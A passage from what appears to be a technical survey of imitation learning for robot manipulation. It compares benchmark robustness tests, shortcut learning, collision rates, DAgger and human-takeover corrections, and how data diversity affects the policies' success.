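Two results from 2026 on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks, seem to contradict each other. Jiang and colleagues tested whether policies had become tuned to the official test's fixed list of starting states by drawing a new list from the same random generator and running three policies 10,000 times each. Success rates went from 97.8% to 97.2%, 97.3% to 97.6% and 97.6% to 97.4%, all within sampling error. Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, swapped the positions of two objects at the start of five LIBERO tasks, and their policies never succeeded.

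In the new list, each object still starts in its usual small area, so the states are new but close to demonstrated ones. The swap puts a coffee pot where every demonstration shows something else.

Kowshik and colleagues also trained their policy differently. LIBERO supplies 50 human demonstrations per task, and high-scoring policies normally use all of them, but they used one. Fine-tuning π0.5 on it gave 38.9% success on the five tasks in their original layout. Practice in the simulator, with a reward for success, then raised this to 88.7%. Both versions scored 0% after the swap. Practice always began from the original layout, so the policy learned to correct its own mistakes there but had no experience of other layouts.

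One demonstration can't show whether the person was reaching for the pot or for the place where it stood. Both explanations fit the demonstration perfectly, just as both rug rewards fit the trips down a clear aisle, and practice in the same layout doesn't show which is right.

In three tasks, Kowshik and colleagues also moved objects by smaller amounts. They placed each object at random within a set distance of its usual position and turned it slightly. The success rates, in per cent, were:

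| Training | Within 5 cm | Within 10 cm | Within 20 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration | 10.4 | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| One demonstration, then practice | 63.6 | 35.6 | 14.2 |
| 50 demonstrations | 79.3 | 63.3 | 24.7 |

In the original positions, the first two policies averaged 13.3% and 85.8% on these tasks. This is better evidence that distance from the demonstrations predicts failure than Cowling's ten ball placements, because the same tasks and objects appear at every distance. It also places the two LIBERO results on one scale of distance, with redrawn starts near the low end and a swap beyond the distance at which even 50 demonstrations gave poor results.

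### Changes that call for a different action

Distance alone doesn't explain which changes lower the success rate. Kowshik and colleagues tested five kinds of change on policies trained from one demonstration. Each entry gives the success rate before and after the change, in per cent.

| Change | Tasks | Cloning only | Cloning, then practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded instruction | 10 | 33.5 → 34.7 | 91.2 → 90.2 |
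| Object's colour, texture or size | 5 | 38.9 → 31.3 | 88.7 → 82.0 |
| Different shape of the same kind of object | 4 | 25.8 → 6.3 | 92.5 → 29.0 |
| Different kind of object | 1 | 37.3 → 0.0 | 98.7 → 2.0 |
| Two objects swapped | 5 | 38.9 → 0.0 | 88.7 → 0.0 |

The second and last rows cover the same five tasks, so the choice of task doesn't explain the contrast between them. A robot needs the same movements for a golden coffee pot as for a grey one, but different movements if the pot is on the other side of the table.

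The average for shape also combines high and low success rates. With a differently shaped bowl, the practised policy still succeeded in 90.7% of runs because the old grip worked. In two tasks with a soup can, the new shape needed a different grip, and success fell from 99.3% to 2.7% and from 82.7% to 2.0%.

Kowshik and colleagues credit π0.5's pretraining for the good results in the first two rows. Pretraining probably helps with colour, but rewording the instruction may have had little effect simply because the policy doesn't use it. A policy fine-tuned on a single task can do that task without the instruction. Testing the policy with an instruction that calls for different behaviour would help distinguish the two explanations.

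### When redrawing does matter

Jiang and colleagues found that changing the blocks' starting positions had a large effect on scores in CALVIN, where a simulated arm receives five instructions in a row and the score is the average number it completes. The most common version uses three table scenes for training and a fourth for testing. In the training data the blocks start anywhere within a range, but in the official test they always start in the same places. Jiang and colleagues drew new positions from the training range and changed nothing else.

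| Policy | Official positions | Redrawn positions | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 4.17 | 3.14 | 25% |
| GR-1 | 3.24 | 2.50 | 23% |
| RoboFlamingo | 2.37 | 1.87 | 21% |

X-VLA, a vision-language-action model, completed all five instructions in 70.9% of runs with the official positions and 45.9% with the redrawn ones. When Jiang and colleagues instead drew new instruction sequences from the official generator, which is closer to what they did in LIBERO, no policy's score changed by more than 0.11.

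Redrawing therefore reveals a weakness only if it produces states outside those the official test already samples. The LIBERO generator never produces such states. In CALVIN, redrawing can, because the training range is much wider than the single arrangement in the test.

Jiang and colleagues interpret the drops in CALVIN scores as overfitting to the narrow test, and note that newer policies' scores fell further. But all three policies lost nearly the same share of their scores, so there is little sign that the newer ones are more overfitted. The comparison also can't rule out that the official positions are easier than an average draw. Under either explanation, a policy's score in one arrangement overstates how well it does across positions included in its training data.

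### Shortcuts

A policy can fit its demonstrations by relying on a pattern that holds in them but not elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues found a likely case in SimplerEnv, a simulated copy of a real robot set-up, where an arm has to put a green block on a yellow one. When they raised the blocks by standing them on other blocks, X-VLA's success rate fell from 59.7% to 31.3%, and another strong policy, Dexbotic, fell from 44.8% to 27.4%. Two weaker policies showed no clear change. The benchmark's single fixed camera makes height hard to judge, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that the policies may rely on every block sitting on the table. Similarly, if the cup robot's policy relied on the shelf being at a particular height, it would work only while the shelf stayed there.

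*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) is an early analysis of shortcut learning in imitation. In its example, a driver brakes for pedestrians, and a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy that sees both the road and the dashboard can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. When it drives on its own, it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after braking begins. A policy that sees only the road drives better, even though it has less information.

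To test this, de Haan and colleagues drew the player's previous action onto the screen in Atari games. Cloned policies then played worse than with the original images. To fix this, they trained one network on many different subsets of the inputs, then used a few runs in the game, or a few questions to an expert, to find the subset that led to good play. The recordings alone couldn't identify that subset because, as in the driving example, the light predicts the driver's braking equally well in held-out recordings.

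The dashboard light misleads the policy even if the environment stays the same, because the policy's own decisions control the light on the road, instead of the driver's decisions as in the recordings. This is policy-induced shift, and it also explains why Spencer and colleagues' car keeps braking after learning to copy its last action. The assumption about block height fails only after an environment shift. A test under the original conditions can therefore expose the two driving shortcuts, as long as the policy is driving, but not the assumption about block height.

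A policy can also score well on a benchmark by using shortcuts. Jiang and colleagues used LIBERO to train a small network of about 90 million parameters that couldn't process instructions and instead received an arbitrary code for each task. On LIBERO's four groups of tasks, it succeeded in 99.0%, 100%, 98.8% and 92.4% of runs, compared with the best published results of 99.8%, 100%, 99.5% and 98.8%. They chose the best of several saved versions by their test scores, which LIBERO permits. Without this selection, the average was 95.1% instead of 97.6%. On RoboCasa, a set of kitchen tasks with more varied scenes, a similar network reached only 18.8%, compared with a published best of 79.2%.

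In SimplerEnv, training data close to the test had the same effect. For each of four tasks, Jiang and colleagues generated 120 scripted demonstrations with objects within a few millimetres and 15 degrees of the official starting positions. Small networks trained on these succeeded in 91 of 96 test runs. The reported score for X-VLA, which has about 40 times as many parameters and broad pretraining, was 92. Jiang and colleagues used their knowledge of the test to adjust the demonstrations, so 91 is not a fair estimate of the networks' ability. But the result shows that a policy can score almost perfectly with almost no generalisation if its demonstrations cover the states in the test.

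### Nineteen kinds of change

*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) applies a wider set of changes to 28 simulated tasks for one or two robot arms. Eleven changes affect what the cameras see, such as colours, textures, lighting, extra objects and the camera's position. Four affect the instruction, three alter the size of objects or their starting pose, and a final condition applies everything at once. Morgan and colleagues trained ACT and π0.5 on 100 demonstrations per task, all generated by a motion planner rather than by people, and ran each policy 200 times on each combination of task and change.

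Morgan and colleagues changed the instructions enough to show whether a policy uses them. ACT did almost equally well with the original instruction, a paraphrase, an instruction for a different task, random English words or no instruction. The researchers conclude that it probably ignores the instruction. Presumably it recognises the task from the scene. Success in the usual test would not reveal this, but a robot using such a policy might still bring the knife when told to leave it and bring the cup.

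On the two-armed tasks, π0.5's success rate fell by 64% when the instruction was paraphrased, 72% with no instruction, 88% with an instruction for a different task and 91% with random words. A policy that follows instructions should fail the original task when told to do another, so the 88% drop is partly correct behaviour that the benchmark counts as failure. The drop under paraphrasing is a weakness, and it contrasts with the π0.5 policies of Kowshik and colleagues, which paraphrases hardly affected. Those policies had one task each and could succeed while ignoring the instruction, whereas Morgan and colleagues' policy had to tell twelve two-armed tasks apart.

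A fall in success can be measured in percentage points or relative to the original success rate. Drops from 20% to 10% and from 90% to 80% are both 10 percentage points, but the first policy has lost half of its success and the second a ninth. For the paraphrases, Morgan and colleagues report falls of both 24.0% and 63.6%, where the first appears to be in percentage points and the second relative to success with the original wording. Percentage points make weak policies look more robust, because their success rates can't fall far. With nothing changed, π0.5 averaged only 12.6% on the two-armed tasks, compared with 44.5% for ACT.

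This affects the comparison between policies under visual changes, where ACT fell about 29 points on average and π0.5 fell between 8 and 10. Morgan and colleagues attribute the difference to π0.5's pretraining and larger image network. Their explanation is plausible, but π0.5 also started lower. They excluded tasks on which a policy began below 10%, which only partly fixes the problem.

Randomising the objects' starting poses seriously reduced both policies' performance, more so on two-armed tasks than on one-armed ones. Making the handled object larger had little effect or improved performance, since a larger banana, for example, is easier to scoop up. Averaging the results over both kinds of change would obscure the effect of randomising poses.

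### Agreement with real robots

Morgan and colleagues compared the simulator with a real arm. They trained one ACT policy on 60 demonstrations for each of five tasks and ran it under seven conditions, 20 times each. Simulated success rates accounted for about half of the variation in real ones (R² = 0.49), and the simulator overestimated success. On the fitted line, a real success rate of 50% corresponds to 58% in simulation, and a real rate of 0% corresponds to 15%.

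Simulation and hardware agreed better on relative effects. When each success rate was divided by the rate with nothing changed, the two differed by 12.3 percentage points on average. That is close enough to detect a change that halves success, but it could hide a small effect. The hardware tests covered size, colour, lighting and a missing instruction. None randomised the objects' poses, so the physical change that caused the most trouble in simulation was not checked on hardware.

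The *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes a benchmark from X Square Robot, a company that builds robots and the models that run them. The benchmark's tabletop demonstrations, 300 per task and mostly from people, all come from a simulated green-screen booth. Policies are tested either in the booth or in scenes with new backgrounds, lighting and tables. Depending on the task, the objects, instructions, cameras and grippers may also change. The company's own policy, the best of the four tested, scored 53.9% in the booth and 34.3% in the new scenes, while π0.5 scored 26.1% and 16.1%.

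Results again varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. The success rate of the company's policy fell only from 82.5% to 80.0% at one task with a spoon, but from 90% to 0% at putting a cup on a plate. Several factors changed together in both tasks, so it isn't clear from the results which one caused the failure with the cup. The same policy never succeeded at picking objects off a turntable in the booth, but it succeeded in 32.5% of runs in the changed scenes. X Square Robot doesn't explain this difference.

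A separate test with a wheeled robot is easier to interpret because only the backgrounds and the look of the tables changed. Over three tasks, the company's policy fell from 58.3% to 5.0% and π0.5 from 29.2% to 0.8%, although each had about 1,000 computer-generated demonstrations per task. In Kowshik and colleagues' experiment, however, a policy trained on one demonstration dropped only a few points when object colours and textures changed. Changes in appearance therefore can't all be treated as harmless. A policy may learn little about ignoring new backgrounds, such as a kitchen, from a thousand demonstrations with the same green background.

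X Square Robot also tested a policy trained only on real demonstrations on eight tasks, both in the real booth and in a simulated copy. The correlation between real and simulated results was 0.74 for success and 0.84 for partial progress. In one task, the policy put a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of real runs and in none of the simulated ones. In another, it put a spoon in a bowl in 100% of real runs and 80% of simulated ones, but in simulation it typically needed many attempts to pick up the spoon, so similar success rates can come from different behaviour. All these runs used the original conditions, so the comparison doesn't show whether the simulator predicts the effect of changing them.

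### Counting collisions as well as successes

A robot can become more dangerous under changed conditions even if its success rate does not fall. *RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) measures both safety and success on 80 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot in an office, a study and two kitchens. It counts a collision if an object the robot had no reason to touch moves more than a centimetre or tilts more than about six degrees, or if the robot keeps pushing on furniture with more than 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water. The cluttered scenes have 6 to 15 extra objects in the space the robot moves through on a normal run.

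The following figures are percentages of all runs, first in clean scenes and then in cluttered ones.

| Policy | Success | Any collision | Success without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 50 → 40 | 9 → 39 | 47 → 28 |
| π0 | 60 → 47 | 15 → 45 | 56 → 33 |
| π0.5 | 70 → 61 | 12 → 32 | 66 → 48 |

Clutter lowered π0.5's success rate by nine percentage points and raised its collision rate by 20 points. Among its successful runs, the share with a collision rose from about 6% to 21%, so its success rate alone gives little idea of how much clutter increased collisions. In the larger kitchen, which had a refrigerator and deep cabinets, about half of X-VLA's successes in clutter involved a collision. π0.5 was the most successful policy and had the fewest collisions in clutter, so a better policy can also be safer.

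These policies had seen clutter in half of their 200 demonstrations per task. Li and colleagues also trained π0.5 on clean scenes only and tested it on 12 of the tasks. Its success rate fell from 71% in clean scenes to 24% in cluttered ones, and only 16% of the cluttered runs succeeded without a collision. When the same number of demonstrations was split evenly between clean and cluttered scenes, 50% of the cluttered runs succeeded, and 36% succeeded without a collision.

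Other changes show a clearer difference between success and safety. When Li and colleagues altered surfaces or swapped in unfamiliar objects, π0's success rate barely changed, from 50% to 49%, but its collisions rose from 27% to 32% of runs. The extra collisions happened in failed runs, about 40% of which involved a collision before the change and about half afterwards. Under blur, changed lighting and small shifts of the image, X-VLA succeeded slightly more often (41% to 44%) but also collided more often (26% to 30%). Differences of three to five points are close to the sampling error for 12 tasks, whereas the differences under clutter are far larger than that error.

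Rewording the instructions reduced success by 6 to 8 points for all three policies and raised collisions by up to 5. The new wordings were harder than plain paraphrases, with changes such as referring to an object by its purpose or mentioning other objects in the scene. Success still fell much less than it did for Morgan and colleagues' π0.5, perhaps because Li and colleagues had trained their policies with 20 different wordings of every instruction.

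Longer tasks also led to more collisions. For π0.5, 19% of runs on single-step tasks had a collision, compared with 32% on tasks that combined two to four steps. Successful runs with a collision stayed at 9% of all runs, while failed runs with a collision rose from 10% to 23%. Li and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate until the robot is so far from the states it was trained on that it can neither finish the task nor avoid obstacles. The results are consistent with compounding error, although they didn't measure the drift.

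The collision rate is still a crude measure of harm. The thresholds exclude the lightest touches, but a bottle pushed two centimetres along a shelf counts the same as a bottle knocked to the floor.

### Control without task demonstrations

General-purpose AI models now control some robots without any demonstrations of the task. X Square Robot tested GPT-6-Astra, an OpenAI model, on its tabletop tasks under changed conditions. The model received images from three cameras and the positions of the robot's joints and grippers, and output target positions for the grippers. It succeeded in 36.2% of runs, compared with 34.3% for the company's own policy with 300 demonstrations for each task.

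X Square Robot doesn't treat the overall difference as established, because GPT-6-Astra had only ten runs in each environment. GPT-6-Astra led the other system 47.0% to 36.4% on tasks that depend mainly on working out what to do, but trailed it 25.3% to 32.1% on tasks that depend mainly on movement. It did much worse at inserting a flower and sweeping up rubbish, but made far more progress at plugging in a charger.

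GPT-6-Astra also took more than 30 seconds to make each decision, and the simulator paused while it did. Without the pause, a slipping cup would have hit the floor long before the model responded. These results therefore provide little evidence of how safely it could control a robot in a room where things keep moving.

Anthropic has compared several ways for general-purpose models to control robots. They range from setting each motor's torque directly, through writing the controller's code or training a controller by reinforcement learning, to giving high-level instructions to a separate pretrained policy that turns them into coordinated joint movements. The tests covered balancing a pendulum and other classic control problems, walking and navigation with legged robots, and grasping and moving objects with an arm. Anthropic reports that models are getting better at robotics. In Project Fetch,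 where Anthropic had its model Claude program a robot dog to bring back a beach ball, Claude got the robot behind the ball but controlled the push poorly. People with some practice could nudge the ball back by watching it and adjusting each command.

None of these systems learned its task from a few demonstrations, so their results aren't evidence that few-demonstration policies generalise better than the tests above suggest. But they show that a robot needn't depend on such demonstrations for everything. If somebody swaps two objects, a model that can recognise a coffee pot may find it in its new place, whereas the policy trained on one demonstration reached for the pot's old place. It's still unclear how much this helps, because X Square Robot ran GPT-6-Astra only under changed conditions, without a control to show how much the changes reduced its performance. When a general-purpose model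 supervises a pretrained controller, the movements still come from that controller, along with any errors it makes in unfamiliar states, so the robot may grip the pot unsafely even if the plan to fetch it is sensible.

### What the simulated changes leave out

Benchmark designers choose changes that a simulator can easily produce and automatically score, such as recolouring a table or moving a bowl. None of these benchmarks tests what the robot does when a person reaches into its path, which may matter more for safety than any of the changes they include. Most of the changes are made before the run begins, so they don't test whether a policy detects a change during the run.

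Simulated physics further narrows the range of conditions that can be tested. Morgan and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator handles only rigid objects and doesn't capture the full complexity of contact, including uncertain friction, materials that give under pressure, and surfaces that stick and then slip. These conditions can make a cup slide out of a gripper. A policy may therefore pass every test of colour and position but still fail on a wet handle, and the problem would not show up in its scores.

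The benchmarks also weight each change without regard to how often it happens in use. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of runs under the original conditions, 80% in dim light and 0% when two objects have swapped places. Counting the two changes equally gives an average fall of 50 points. In a particular home, the light might be dim in half of all runs and the objects swapped in one run out of 200. Dim light would then lower overall success by 5 points, and swaps by less than half a point. Swaps could still cause most of the harm, however, if they made the arm sweep a full glass off the table. Estimating the harm requires the probability of each change in that home and the damage that follows from it, which simulated success rates don't measure.

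## Training experiments that widen coverage

The simulation tests show when policies fail, but they don't prove that missing training data cause the failures, because changing the test conditions can also make the task harder. Training experiments test this by changing the data. If a policy fails because its demonstrations leave out certain states, adding demonstrations of those states should help more than adding the same amount of familiar data.

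### Labelling the states the robot reaches

DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, adds the states that the policy's own actions lead to. It has five steps:

1. A person demonstrates the task, and the program trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy runs the robot, and the computer records the states it reaches.
3. For each of these states, the person gives the action they would have taken.
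4. The program adds these pairs to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on everything.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and at the end the program keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

Let eᵢ be the error rate of the policy from round i in the states it reaches itself. Let ε_N be the lowest average error that any single policy could have on the states from all N rounds. Ross and colleagues show that

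(1/N) Σᵢ eᵢ ≤ ε_N + γ_N

where γ_N shrinks towards zero as N grows. It shrinks because each policy is the best fit to all the earlier rounds, and one more round changes that fit less and less. At least one policy does no worse than the average, so its error in its own states is at most ε_N + γ_N. By the uHε bound, where u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the person then takes over, that policy's extra cost is at most uHε_N plus a constant once there are enough rounds.

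The guarantee is weak if no single policy can fit the states from every round, because ε_N is then large. It also requires the training loss to be strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), a condition that neural networks generally don't satisfy. If each round has only a few runs, the proof requires a number of rounds that grows with H², although Ross and colleagues expect that a finer analysis would require only about H.

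In the DAgger experiments, 20 rounds were enough to show a large effect. One experiment used Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A person supplied the steering, and a linear model learned to predict it from an image of 25 by 19 pixels. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 states. When every lap came from the person's own driving, more laps didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly identical and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

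Because the amounts of data were equal, the difference in results came from the choice of states. But a linear formula can't copy a person exactly, so the kart was bound to stray. It might have strayed less with a larger network.

The second game was Super Mario Bros., where a planning program with access to the game's internal state replaced the human expert. The planner always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so its recordings didn't show what to do right next to one. The cloned policy often got stuck there, and more recordings didn't help. DAgger's early policies got stuck too, but the planner then labelled those states with the right action. With DAgger, Mario eventually covered an average distance of 2,980 on stages about 4,250 long. Letting the planner make some decisions in early rounds raised this slightly, to 3,030. Ross and colleagues suggest that this gave the learner a wider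 variety of states, with fewer repeats of Mario stuck in one place.

### The cost of running an unfinished policy

The game puts the kart back on the track when it falls, but a real robot has no such reset. DAgger also gives the policy control from the first round, when it is least reliable. If the cup has to be over somebody's hand before a person can label that state, collecting the data may cause the injury it is meant to help prevent.

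People also label badly when they aren't in control. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) describes a driver who has to give steering commands while the policy drives. The car doesn't respond to those commands, so the driver reacts late and then overcorrects. The driver also has to label many states that neither a person nor a good policy would visit. DAgger's option of giving the person control of randomly chosen decisions doesn't solve this. The switching feels unnatural and makes people's commands noisier, as Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023) point out in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*.

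### Taking over only when needed

In human-gated DAgger, or HG-DAgger, a person watches the policy run, takes over when it gets into trouble and then hands back control. The policy trains on the person's commands during these takeovers. Expert Intervention Learning, which Spencer and colleagues proposed in 2020, also uses the moments when the person does not intervene.

When a program lets a car drift towards the edge of a track, a person can take over, steer it back to the middle and let go. The person's commands show how to recover. The takeover is also evidence that the car was in a bad state, and the person's earlier inaction is evidence that the states before it were good enough. The program turns both judgements into constraints on the values it assigns to actions. In tests with a real and a simulated car, it learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples of human control, or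 about one minute, not counting the time the person spent watching.

Takeovers require less work from the person than DAgger does, but they provide less information. Spencer and colleagues note that learning the best action in every state would require asking the person about every state, so they aim for a policy good enough that the person doesn't step in. DAgger's guarantee doesn't directly apply to takeovers, because the person gives no action for most of the states the robot reaches. Takeovers also prevent harm only if the person notices the danger in time.

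*Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (Ingelhag, Munkeby and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of takeovers on a real arm that scoops rice from one bowl into another. The researchers first trained a Diffusion Policy on 20 demonstrations. An operator then watched it and took over when it was about to spill rice or otherwise go wrong. The researchers tested each resulting policy in ten 45-second runs.

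| Training recordings | Total length | Average amount of rice moved |
|---|---|---|
| 20 demonstrations | 272 s | 4.0 g |
| 40 demonstrations | 574 s | 19.8 g |
| 20 demonstrations and 20 takeovers | 378 s | 35.4 g |
| 60 demonstrations | 869 s | 41.0 g |
| 20 demonstrations and 40 takeovers | 466 s | 49.2 g |

The advantage of takeovers is about three times its standard error with 40 recordings, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but only about 1.6 times with 60. Going from 40 to 60 demonstrations doubled the amount of rice in Ingelhag and colleagues' results, although they argue that extra demonstrations add little once a policy has learned the easy parts of a task.

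### Corrections compared with extra demonstrations

In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest comparison between datasets with equal numbers of recordings. They taught a robot with two arms and two 20-joint hands to handle a marker pen. After fine-tuning π0.5 on 200 demonstrations of each task, they added either more demonstrations or two rounds of 50 corrections. They trained every policy afresh from the same pretrained model for the same number of steps.

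Corrections led to higher success rates on all four tasks that allowed them, at both 250 and 300 recordings. When the robot had to pass a marker between its hands, the success rate rose from 10% to 65% after 50 corrections and to 70% after 100, with 20 test runs for each figure.

The marker's starting positions stayed within the range of the demonstrations and the lighting barely changed, so environment shift doesn't explain the original failures. The result is good evidence that policy-induced shift was taking the robot into states missing from the 200 demonstrations. But half of every training batch came from the newest 50 corrections, so the difficult moments also had more weight in training, which may account for some of the improvement.

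Corrections also take longer to collect. Including resets and time spent watching, 100 corrections took about 3.9 worker-hours, enough time to collect about 195 demonstrations. *VR-DAgger* (2026) describes a faster method, in which a program selects two-second clips where the policy is uncertain, so the supervisor doesn't have to watch whole runs. Depending on the task, a recording then took 10 to 13 seconds instead of 17 to 21, and at most 2.3 seconds more than a plain demonstration.

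In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, when the operator stops a run, the robot first returns to a position from the previous five seconds, so that the correction starts before the error has grown. This works only if the objects also return to their earlier positions. Zhu and colleagues couldn't use corrections for turning the marker within one hand, because moving the fingers back doesn't restore the marker's position, just as it wouldn't restore a dropped cup's.

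The second round of corrections helped less than the first on three of the four tasks. The robot still failed too often at two tasks, passing the marker and turning it in one hand, so Zhu and colleagues let it practise them. They kept the trained policy fixed and trained a small network to adjust its movements, using a person's judgement of whether each run succeeded or failed. Success rose from 70% to 100% for passing the marker after 150 practice runs, and from 50% to 100% for turning it after 100. Practice covers states the robot reaches by itself, without anyone having to demonstrate the right action there. But it requires trying random variations on a real robot, so Zhu and colleagues limited the adjustments and joint speeds. It also covers only the conditions present during practice, which is why Kowshik and colleagues' practised policies still failed when two objects swapped places.

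Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, used far fewer recordings. They fine-tuned X-VLA on 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations, then recorded five runs in which a person could take over several times. The policies with takeovers used HG-DAgger. Each success rate below is a percentage of 25 runs.

| Task | 10 demonstrations | 10 demonstrations and 5 runs with takeovers | 20 demonstrations | 30 demonstrations |
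|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a towel | 32 | 32 | 36 | 60 |
| Put a carrot in a pot | 40 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Put a lemon in a drawer | 0 | 68 | 4 | 0 |

For the lemon, five runs with takeovers improved the policy more than 20 extra demonstrations did. The policy trained on 30 demonstrations completed just over half of the task's three stages on average but never finished the task, which suggests a recurring failure that takeovers could target. For the towel, takeovers made no difference, while extra demonstrations eventually helped. The differences for the carrot are small enough to be due to chance.

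Some policies are too weak to benefit from corrections. *Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025) recommends waiting until the original policy succeeds at least 10% to 20% of the time, although X-VLA started from 0% on the lemon task. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey, cites a clothes-folding project where extra demonstrations helped less and less while corrections kept helping.

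### Early and late takeovers

An operator who waits for a robot policy to make a mistake before taking over records mostly recoveries. The policy may then learn to make recovery movements when nothing is wrong. Jiang and colleagues gave the operator a headset that displays the policy's planned movement for the next 1.5 seconds, so that the operator could step in before the mistake. Policies trained on these early takeovers made about a tenth as many unnecessary recovery movements as those trained on late takeovers.

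The best time for a person to take over from the robot depends on how the policy learns from the recordings. When the policy cloned the corrections, early takeovers didn't consistently raise the success rate. A mix of two early and three late runs gave the highest success on all four tasks, between 36% and 60%. When a second method trained the policy to prefer the person's commands to the ones it had planned, the policy succeeded in 40% to 68% of runs with early takeovers but in only 0% to 20% with the mix.

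Safety during training conflicts here with safety in use. An early takeover keeps the robot out of a dangerous state, but the recording then doesn't show how to get out of it. Jiang and colleagues counted recovery movements only in successful runs and only when nothing had gone wrong, so their tenfold difference doesn't show how well either kind of policy recovers when recovery is needed.

Corrections can also introduce new shortcuts. In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026), the original demonstrations took place inside a cage and the corrections outside it. When training used only the human-controlled part of each correction run, the policy could exploit this difference, and it got worse. Including some of the policy-controlled part worked better than using only the human-controlled part or the whole run.

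### More rooms and objects

Corrections recorded in one room help with the robot's own mistakes there, but they don't show it how to act in another room. To study environment shift, researchers vary the rooms and objects in the demonstrations. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) did this on an unusually large scale, with over 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 runs on real robots. People recorded the demonstrations with hand-held grippers, which are easy to carry between places. Each Diffusion Policy learned a single task.

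For the two main tasks, pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its mat, the researchers recorded up to 120 demonstrations with each object or in each place. They trained policies on different subsets of these demonstrations and tested them only with new objects, in new places, or both. Testers scored each step of a run, with 1 as the maximum. Policies trained with eight objects scored above 0.8 on new objects in the same room, and those trained with 32 scored above 0.9. When the training data included few objects or places, new places were harder than new objects.

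The gap to a perfect score roughly followed a power law:

1 − score ≈ β × Xᵅ

Here X is the number of objects, places or pairs of the two, and α is negative, so every doubling of X shrinks the gap by the same factor. There was no clear power law for the number of demonstrations. With 8, 16 and 32 pairs, scores stopped improving at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations in total, or about 50 per pair. Beyond that, adding a new place improved scores more than adding another demonstration in an old one.

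The study then tested this recipe of 32 pairs, with 50 demonstrations each, in eight new places with new objects. Average success ranged from 85% to 92.5% across the two main tasks and two new ones, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Five runs in each place are too few to show how much success varies from place to place. For pouring water, the standard deviation across the eight places was 19 percentage points, but chance alone would produce about 16.

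The fitted curve predicts that raising the score for placing the mouse from 0.93 to 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs instead of 32, about 37 times as many. At 50 demonstrations per pair, that is about 60,000 demonstrations. Each curve is fitted to six points, and Gao and colleagues warn that the exponents from such fits are uncertain because real-robot success rates come from few trials.

Later work has mostly extended the idea to other kinds of variety. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) marks the target object with a box in the image and varies the number of objects that the policy learns to handle. Its real-robot tasks include fetching a particular drink from a shelf. *Teach and Grow* (2026) describes studies that estimate which factor, such as lighting or object position, most needs more data. Gao and colleagues also cite a study in which adding new robot body designs to the training data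 improved control of unfamiliar robots substantially more than adding data for a fixed set of designs. They conclude that gains from diversity are consistent, although controlled studies are still rare.

The size of the gain depends on the task. In *Simulation-Driven Imitation Learning for Biosignals-Free Shared-Autonomy Prosthetic Grasping* (2026), increasing the number of training objects from 10 to 100 raised the success rate on new objects from 27% to 42%. Adding both rooms and objects helped more than adding either alone. Even with 100 objects, the policy failed more often than it succeeded, so the 32 pairs that were enough for pouring water won't be enough for every task.

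### When variety makes the data worse

A wider range of states doesn't always improve a policy. Belkhale and colleagues define the quality of a set of demonstrations by how closely the states that the trained policy reaches match the demonstrator's. They prove that

difference between their states ≤ (1/H) Σₜ (H − t) × (difference between their actions at decision t)

where t runs from 0 to H − 1 and the difference in actions refers to the states the robot reaches. Both differences are measured as a KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. As in the derivation of the H²ε bound, disagreements early in a run count most. Good data should therefore cover the states the robot will reach and make the demonstrator's response there easy to learn. These aims can conflict. A person who grips a cup by the rim one day and by the handle the next covers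 more states, but the policy then has fewer examples of each grip.

Belkhale and colleagues simulated a robot putting a square nut on a peg under the control of a scripted demonstrator. They added random disturbances either to the robot's movement or to the demonstrator's commands, at levels that gave the same spread of states. With 200 demonstrations, policies trained on noisy commands did only moderately worse than those trained on noisy movement. With 50, they did much worse because they had too few examples to average out the noise. Adding more movement noise improved the policy only up to a point, after which the demonstrations were spread too thinly. Zhang and colleagues' noise injection avoids the problem with noisy commands because it records the command the demonstrator intended.

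Demonstrations by people of different skill levels show a similar conflict. Each group in the table supplied 100 demonstrations for each of two simulated tasks, one with the nut and one with a can.

| Demonstrators | Success with the nut | Success with the can | Decisions per demonstration (nut, can) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 36% | 56% | 190, 140 |
| Okay | 12% | 40% | 250, 180 |
| Worse | 2% | 22% | 350, 300 |

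Of the three groups of demonstrators, the worst produced the most varied states in both tasks, but the policies trained on their data did worst. Belkhale and colleagues attribute this to inconsistent behaviour, such as grasping different parts of the nut. Their measure of consistency didn't capture this because it compares actions one decision at a time. By that measure, the worst group was no less consistent than the best.

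Anyone recording 50 demonstrations for the cup robot would therefore benefit from varying the cups, shelves and starting positions but using the same grip and route where possible.

### Coordinates that make new states familiar

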